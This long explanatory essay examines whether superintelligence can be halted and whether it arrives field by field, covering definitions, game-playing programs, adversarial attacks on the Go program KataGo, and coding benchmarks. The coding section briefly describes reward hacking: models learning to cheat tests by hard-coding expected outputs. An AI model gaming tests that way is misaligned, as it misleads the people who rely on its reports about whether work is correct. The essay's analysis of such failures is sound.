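# Can the development of superintelligence be stopped, and will it arrive one domain at a time?

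## What do "superintelligence", "domain by domain" and "unstoppable" mean?

Two claims recur in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence. One is that nobody can stop the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that far exceeds human experts across virtually all cognitive tasks. The other is that machines will overtake people one field at a time, as they did in chess and Go and may be doing in software, and that no single system will become better than people at everything at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to making both claims in a single paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" and that stopping or pausing its development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The remark about domains describes progress so far and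 does not rule out a single system that ends up better than people at everything.

Readers can agree with both remarks but interpret them differently. "Domain after domain" could describe many specialised machines or one broad machine whose abilities mature at different times. "Infeasible" could mean that a pause would fail or that nobody would try one. People also have very different standards for what counts as "superintelligence".

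### The height of the bar

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word to mean any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that excels in only one domain therefore doesn't qualify. Bostrom gave no figure for how wide the margin must be or how many domains it must cover.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to define superintelligence more concretely in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It must also work perhaps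 ten or more times faster than they do. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because human performance improves as tools do. If they could use any tools, they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then hand it the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than they are.

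Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent only once a large group of humans can't improve on its results. They decided against it, partly because people using AI to amplify their own abilities might still be able to contribute for a long time. They also concede that a system that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive, even if they agree on all the facts.

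AGI has even more competing definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores systems from 0% to 100% against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) collects these and several other definitions and argues that none of them works, mainly because humans are not general in the first place. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by comparison with other people and is bad at it compared with a computer.

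That is a fair objection to the word "general". It is a much weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which only requires comparing a system with people on a broad range of tasks that people care about.

### A score for general intelligence

The DeepMind definitions draw on an earlier attempt to measure general intelligence as a number. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defines each part of that phrase precisely. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

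Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can be described in this way.

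The score adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which that total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, though even the most complicated ones add a little.

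The sum is higher for agents that do well in many environments. A perfect chess program earns its full reward in chess and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach it in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. Goldfeder and colleagues add that no system with finite resources could do well over such a vast set of tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the weights. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight by appeal to Occam's razor,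 the maxim that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, but it is not obvious why a maxim about choosing hypotheses should determine which tasks matter most.

Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score as an aid to thought rather than a test. They take from it the idea of a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are far apart, with no sharp line where either begins. At the far end is a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

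The formula is awkward for the question of domains because it puts no condition on what goes on inside the agent. In Legg and Hutter's terms, a thousand specialised programs behind a dispatcher that sends each problem to the right one would be a single agent, and it would score well if the programs together handled a wide enough range of problems. Because the score is a single total, it also doesn't show whether the agent is moderately skilled in every domain or brilliant in some and incompetent in others.

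### Depth and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems separately by performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the performance thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). From the second level up, the thresholds compare a system with skilled adults.

| Level | Performance | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
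|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots as of 2024 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile | Voice assistants | Nothing as of 2024 |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | Nothing as of 2024 |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | Nothing as of 2024 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Superintelligence; nothing as of 2024 |

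AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it corresponds to the "Competent" row of the right-hand column. Their superintelligence lies somewhat beyond the bottom row, because it has to beat large groups of experts, not just each individual expert. A system like AlphaFold is narrow and superhuman, because it is better than any human in its own field but of little use outside it.

The grid has only two columns, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this makes generality all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality instead. The grid is also hard to use for settling how superhuman ability will arrive, because it ranks a general system by the minimum it reaches across most tasks. A model that outperformed every mathematician but couldn't reliably manage a calendar would get a low rank that didn't reflect its mathematical ability. Such uneven ability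 is no longer far-fetched. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues were describing existing models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to be AGI.

### Specialists, generalists and the order of events

Machines might come to surpass people in at least three ways. In the first, *separate specialists*, superhuman ability comes from many systems, each built or trained for one field. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for this kind of future, reasoning that a system with limited resources does better at a task if it uses none of them on unrelated tasks. In the second, the *uneven generalist*, one broad system passes human level in different fields at different times. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, writing that the abilities of actual systems may well be "jagged" relative to human ones. In the third, *uniform superiority*, one system becomes better than humans at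 everything at about the same time.

Both specialist systems and a generalist with uneven abilities would advance domain by domain, so a list of dates can't show which kind of progress is happening. Machines beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Later victories in other fields could each belong to a new machine, or they could all belong to successive versions of one. To distinguish these cases, we need to know which system won each time and what else it could do.

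If superintelligence arrived as separate specialists, the best system in each field would be one built for that field, and general models would trail it even as they improved. Training on one kind of task would bring little or no improvement on others (researchers call such improvement "transfer"). A hospital that wanted superhuman diagnosis and superhuman scheduling would need two products, and it could infer almost nothing from progress on the first about when to expect the second.

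If the system were instead an uneven generalist, the same model would lead or nearly lead in several unrelated fields while failing at others that people find easy. Training in one field would improve its performance in others, though by unequal amounts. Rival developers' models would probably share many of the same weak spots, because the weaknesses would come from the field itself (good answers might be hard to tell from bad ones, for instance) and not from one company's neglect.

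If AI is heading toward uniform superiority, the gaps between fields should close. Each new model would improve most where its predecessor was worst, and AI would pass human experts in law, physics and management at around the same time. A long, stable lag in some fields would be evidence against this. Early unevenness would be weaker evidence, because a sudden general advance could still take AI past experts in all the remaining fields later. Some people expect such an advance from recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds it up further.

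Real systems may not fit these definitions neatly. A company can train one general model and then tune copies of it for medicine or tax law, so customers see a specialist. The question then is how much of the skill comes from the shared training and how much from the tuning.

What it means for superintelligence to "arrive" also depends on which picture we use. An uneven generalist becomes superintelligent only when it surpasses humans in the last few important fields, and by then it may have been superhuman in most others for years. With separate specialists, there may be no date when superintelligence arrives, unless we count the whole collection as a single system.

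### What would make it unstoppable

People call AI "unstoppable" in three senses, often without noticing when they switch between them. The first is that nobody is able to stop it, as nobody could stop the tide. The second is that it could be stopped but nobody will do it, just as a government with enough police could end private motoring but none will. The third is that stopping it would do unreasonable harm. Someone who says that a country cannot stop using antibiotics probably means this, because absurdly many people would die.

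The first claim, that no one *could* halt development, means that no government, company or alliance has the power to do so, perhaps because the knowledge has spread too widely or the work is too easy to hide. A proven method of finding the largest training runs and shutting them down against the wishes of the people running them would refute this claim.

Someone who says that no one *will* stop the development of superintelligence accepts that the means exist but predicts that no one who has them will use them. This is a prediction about incentives, and a binding agreement that held for some years would be strong evidence against it. Unlike a natural force such as the tide, the obstacle also depends partly on belief, because a government convinced that its rivals will continue has one more reason to continue itself.

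The claim that a halt would mean giving up too much is a value judgement. Someone can make it while thinking a halt would be quite easy to arrange, so no discovery about enforcement would prove it wrong.

Amodei's phrase covers more than one of these meanings. "Undesirable" refers to the drawbacks of stopping, and "infeasible" could have either of the other two meanings, though his fear that authoritarian states would build AI first suggests a worry about who would really stop. Amodei also thinks that developers should slow down, which is consistent because a halt stops the development of more capable systems, while pacing only slows it. An argument that a halt is hopeless doesn't necessarily apply to pacing.

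People also use "unstoppable" in a fourth sense, to mean that nobody could switch off or control a finished superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes this kind of warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. The warning may be right, and it is one reason people give for wanting a halt. But it concerns how a machine that does not yet exist would behave, and it leaves open whether people can decide not to build it.

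### The word in Washington

A law to halt superintelligence would have to define it, which would be harder now that the US government uses the term for artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The name had beaten "superior intelligence" in a poll of Trump's social media followers, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

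The order, as Giella quotes it, defines Super Intelligence as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing section of the United States Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. The order sets no threshold of ability, so a program that recommends films would qualify. An official statement that an agency has adopted Super Intelligence is therefore not evidence that anything superintelligent exists.

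No new legal definition seems to have followed. Stanciuc reports that the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft one for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no draft appears to have been public by early December. Trump also called on Congress to write the new name into law, but Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order itself leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

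Some members of Congress still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the week before Trump signed the order. They plainly did not mean to ban software that recommends films. Representative Ted Lieu has predicted, in a post that Giella quotes, that Congress will not adopt "SI" except for a frontier model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

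## What did superhuman game-playing programs show?

Chess engines are the standard example of narrow superhuman systems. Programs have also beaten or matched the best players of Go, shogi, poker and StarCraft. Researchers have published how most of these programs work, so we can check how much skill carried over from one game to the next and how reliable it was.

### From handwritten rules to self-play

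When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it relied heavily on human knowledge. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe its two main parts as a handcrafted formula for scoring positions and alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips any branch that can't beat one it has already found. Engineers refined this design for the next two decades. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored positions by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a carefully tuned weight. Nobody managed to write a comparably good formula for Go.

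AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, got around the problem by using neural networks to judge positions. After training on thousands of human games, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

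AlphaZero begins with a network whose parameters are random, so its first games are nonsense. For any position the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the final result, v. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a tree search, simulating many continuations and favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The search ends with a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than the network's first guess because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

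(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those produced by the search. The third, where θ is the network's parameters and c is a constant, discourages large parameters. After enough games, the network immediately finds the moves that once required a search, and a search using the improved network finds even better moves.

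| Game | Overtook during training | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

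The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so four hours of chess training amounted to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. During matches, though, it examined far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million.

AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out which position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that doesn't need them. MuZero learns a model of the game that predicts only what its search needs: the reward, the likely good moves and the eventual result. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on a standard set of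 57 Atari video games after 12 hours of training on 20 billion frames, which would take more than ten years to play at the console's normal speed.

### A general method that made specialists

Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of three games: chess, shogi and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. But the training method was general, with all three instances using the same type of network and the same settings, apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves.

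By the definitions in the previous section, these programs are separate specialists, with no sign of transfer from one game to another. Machines passed the best humans at chess nineteen years before they did so at Go, partly because people needed time to work out how to build a machine that could win at Go. AlphaZero then used one training method to reach a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Specialists can therefore arrive almost together once one method produces all of them, so a long gap between two past victories is poor evidence that future ones will be as far apart.

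This method did not cover every game. In poker, the value of a hand depends on what the opponents believe about it. A player who bets only on strong cards reveals them, so good players have to bluff unpredictably and in the right proportions. AlphaZero's search assigns a value to a position that both sides can see, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information either.

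Libratus and Pluribus played poker at a superhuman level, according to *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They used a different kind of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program calculates how much better each alternative choice would have done, a difference called regret, and then makes the choices with high regret more often. In a two-player game, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

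StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time and can't see most of the map, needed yet another approach. DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games, then trained in a league of programs, some of which were built only to find weaknesses in the others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make a more modest claim for AlphaStar than for the poker programs, saying that it rivalled top professionals.

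### How to beat a superhuman Go program

AlphaZero's self-play included no such specialist attackers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built some to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaZero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary, a second program whose only goal was to beat that copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the numbers inside it.

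One adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games with 0.13% as much training as KataGo. Because this looks more like a loophole than a weakness at Go, Wang and colleagues patched it and trained a new adversary against the patched version. This adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

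The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the adversary plays terrible Go and loses to ordinary amateurs. No single rating can represent these circular results. "Superhuman" describes a Go program's average result against opponents who play normally, and a program with a superhuman average can still play some positions worse than a beginner. Human experts have since learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

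KataGo's developer tried to fix the flaw by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained the adversary in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They then ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, but a new adversary with less than 5% of the defender's training still won 81% of games. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind language models, didn't help either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people can easily handle all of these variations.

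Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the flaw. A program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot never faces one that exploits it. The flaw doesn't mean KataGo is weak, since finding it took a dedicated search against a fixed copy of the program.

 

Even so, in Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, experts have ten years to study the system. Given that long with KataGo, they would surely find the ring attack, so KataGo would not count as superintelligent even within Go.

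### General language models at the chessboard

Chess also allows a direct comparison between specialist programs and the general language models of 2026. Chess strength is measured in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 91%.

Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. A chess network taken from the open-source engine Leela scores 2987 on the same scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). These ratings imply that the network would take about 99% of the points against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The network has only 240 million parameters and can play at nearly superhuman strength without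 search, and full engines are even stronger.

General models are improving quickly, however. On the public leaderboard chessbenchllm, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a rating of 1334, while Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, has 2243. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games, and ratings from different tests don't match well. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has only 1587 on this leaderboard. But a gain of roughly 900 points in nineteen months is too large to be noise. The best general models now play like strong club players, and grandmaster level no longer looks remote.

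Language models' skill at chess doesn't closely track their general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, has about the same rating on chessbenchllm as GPT-5.6 Sol, released almost three years later. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867, and about one in 55 of the moves it first proposes is illegal, a mistake no working chess engine makes.

Specialised training closes much of the gap. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to the Leela network and trained the pair to explain its moves, reaching 2697. Most of that skill came from the network. Early in training, the joined model scored 1782, while the language model scored 514 without the network. Novaknown compares the 514 with the 2697, which is unfair because the 2697 came later in training.

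A general model can also call a chess engine. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language model sends positions to the engine Leela and reads its analysis. The user gets superhuman chess from what looks like a single general model, although the language model itself has not improved at chess.

### AlphaFold and the value of solved examples

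AlphaFold is the best-known narrow superhuman system outside games. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which laboratories otherwise determine by slow and expensive measurement. In a 2020 test, organisers gave competing teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes were not yet public, and many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements.

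AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over about half a century. Self-play would not have worked, because a program can't discover a protein's true shape by competing against itself. A specialist program can therefore master a field that doesn't resemble a game, but it needs some other source of correct answers, and few fields have a public archive of comparable size and quality.

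"Superhuman" also means something slightly different for AlphaFold. No person could work out a complicated protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so the alternative to AlphaFold was laboratory experiments, which still supply the evidence that a prediction is right.

### What made games tractable

Three properties of board games helped programs reach superhuman play. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the consequences of any move. The score is unambiguous and known as soon as the game ends. Each practice game also takes little time or computation, so a program can play millions of them, and it can lose most of the early ones without harming anybody.

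Between Deep Blue and MuZero, researchers removed the need for a handwritten formula, then for human games, then for the rules. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses part of this history to argue that researchers are good at overcoming obstacles and will probably overcome those that remain. That is a fair description of the field's past. But MuZero still practised inside a game that responded instantly and kept score. None of these programs learned without quick, plentiful practice and a clear result, so we can't infer from their success how soon machines will master fields that offer neither.

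Formal mathematics comes closest to a game, because a proof checker applies exact rules to accept or reject each proof, and a program can try as often as its computing power allows. It is a clear example of a *checkable task*, one whose result a computer can verify automatically and with little computation. Much of programming is also checkable, at least where good tests exist, and so are some engineering problems. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version of MuZero that controls video compression, where software can immediately measure file size and picture quality.

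Robotics is harder. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that earlier planning programs couldn't be used there because they needed exact rules or an accurate simulator. A learned model removes only part of the difficulty, because real robots practise slowly and break things. In medicine, a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and can't ethically try many bad ones first. Company strategy is harder still, since a firm gets one attempt under conditions that never recur, and its directors may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded.

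## How close is AI to superhuman performance in writing software?

Programmers were using automated tests to check their work long before anyone trained an AI model to program. A test is a small program that runs another program and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a tax calculator might enter an income of £50,000 and fail unless the calculator returns the correct tax. Large projects have thousands of these tests, and a computer can often run them all in minutes.

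Software is the first large commercial field to resemble a board game. A programming language has exact rules, tests provide a score, and a failed attempt on a copy of the code wastes some computing time but harms nobody. Public archives also hold millions of past bugs and their fixes, which give developers a stock of solved examples like the one AlphaFold needed. The resemblance is incomplete because passing tests, unlike winning at chess, is not the whole aim.

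### Training on tests

The models that write software begin as general language models. They learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes a lot of code, which teaches them what programs usually look like. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward behind AlphaZero. A typical round has four steps:

1. A developer takes a project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, together with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.
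2. The model receives a description of the bug and a sealed-off copy of the project, in which it can read files, edit them and run commands. It makes several separate attempts.
3. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any of them fails.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, making it more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the worse ones.

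In a common version of the last step, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is above or below the average for that task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes count for +0.75 each and the six failures for −0.25 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. AlphaZero never had this problem because it played against itself, so its opponent was always equally good. A coding model that has mastered its exercises needs harder ones, and someone has to check that their tests are correct.

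The results suggest that the training improves the skills it targets. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and AI companies had deliberately sought improvement. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code without external tools. Recent training has not focused on that set-up, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had little early data for comparison.

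### What tests miss

A program can pass every test and still contain bugs or be hard to maintain. Suppose a user reports that a shop's website charges the wrong postage on large orders. A model might correct the calculation on the checkout page and pass the test, but leave the same mistake on the page for repeat orders, which the user didn't mention. Or it might copy two hundred lines of code instead of reusing an existing function. The program would work, but programmers would have to fix any fault in those lines twice.

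Tests also can't check for requirements that nobody wrote down. Someone who asks for a button to delete an account probably wants a confirmation step before the account is deleted. A model that learns only from tests may also learn to cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

These weaknesses also affect the tests that researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, until recently one of the best-known coding benchmarks, gives a model real problem reports from public Python projects and runs tests on its repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a good score could reflect memory. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which can happen when a test requires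 a particular repair that the problem report doesn't specify.

Remembering the original programmer's solutions raised models' scores, and faulty tests lowered them. Neither error mattered much when models were solving a third of the problems. Once scores neared the maximum, though, a model could gain the last few points mainly by remembering or guessing what the programmer had done.

### Tasks that take people days

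METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different scale: how long a task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and times them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that we can write as

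P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's *time horizon* and β describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its results varied a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

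In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year and reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned since May that its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

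The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the trend.

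Doublings of AI time horizons also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models passed the easier range long ago, so this criticism applies more to the early part of METR's graph than to the recent part.

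The horizon is a less clear guide to performance on ordinary work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced team member would already know the code and might finish much sooner. The tasks are also unusually clean, with full instructions and a clear measure of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

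### Inside the companies

Two AI companies have published figures on their own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He defines a model's horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the same models, benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Measured against the strongest model that Naam estimates for September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, implying horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

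Those ratios look worse than the evidence warrants. The benchmark side is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, and the comparison depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison nearer to 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's 27 hours. The gap is then about tenfold, though the models and the tasks both differ. Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. They added that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead.

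Even a tenfold gap matters to an employer who wants to hand over a week's work, but it would shift a forecast by only a year if horizons keep growing tenfold annually. Naam disputes that horizons are growing that fast in practice, and says OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

OpenAI's results also vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models efficiently. No single horizon describes how well agents do both kinds of software work at the company.

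### Would the maintainer accept it?

FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, tries to measure what ordinary tests miss. Most open-source projects have maintainers, experienced programmers who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than twenty maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria, which cover correctness, style, the quality of the model's own tests and whether the change stays within the scope of the task.

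Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total across all the criteria. An acceptable change can still lose marks for lesser faults, so the share of a model's changes that a maintainer would accept is at least as high as its average score.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria reward thoroughness, such as finding every instance of a bug when the user has mentioned only one. Cognition contrasts these tasks with Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, where one task asks for a faster version of a software library and specifies the required speed, the cases to handle and the features to leave out. Models have become very good at following such instructions,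 but they still struggle to work out what a user intended or to foresee the later effects of a change.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Share of the older score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 56% |

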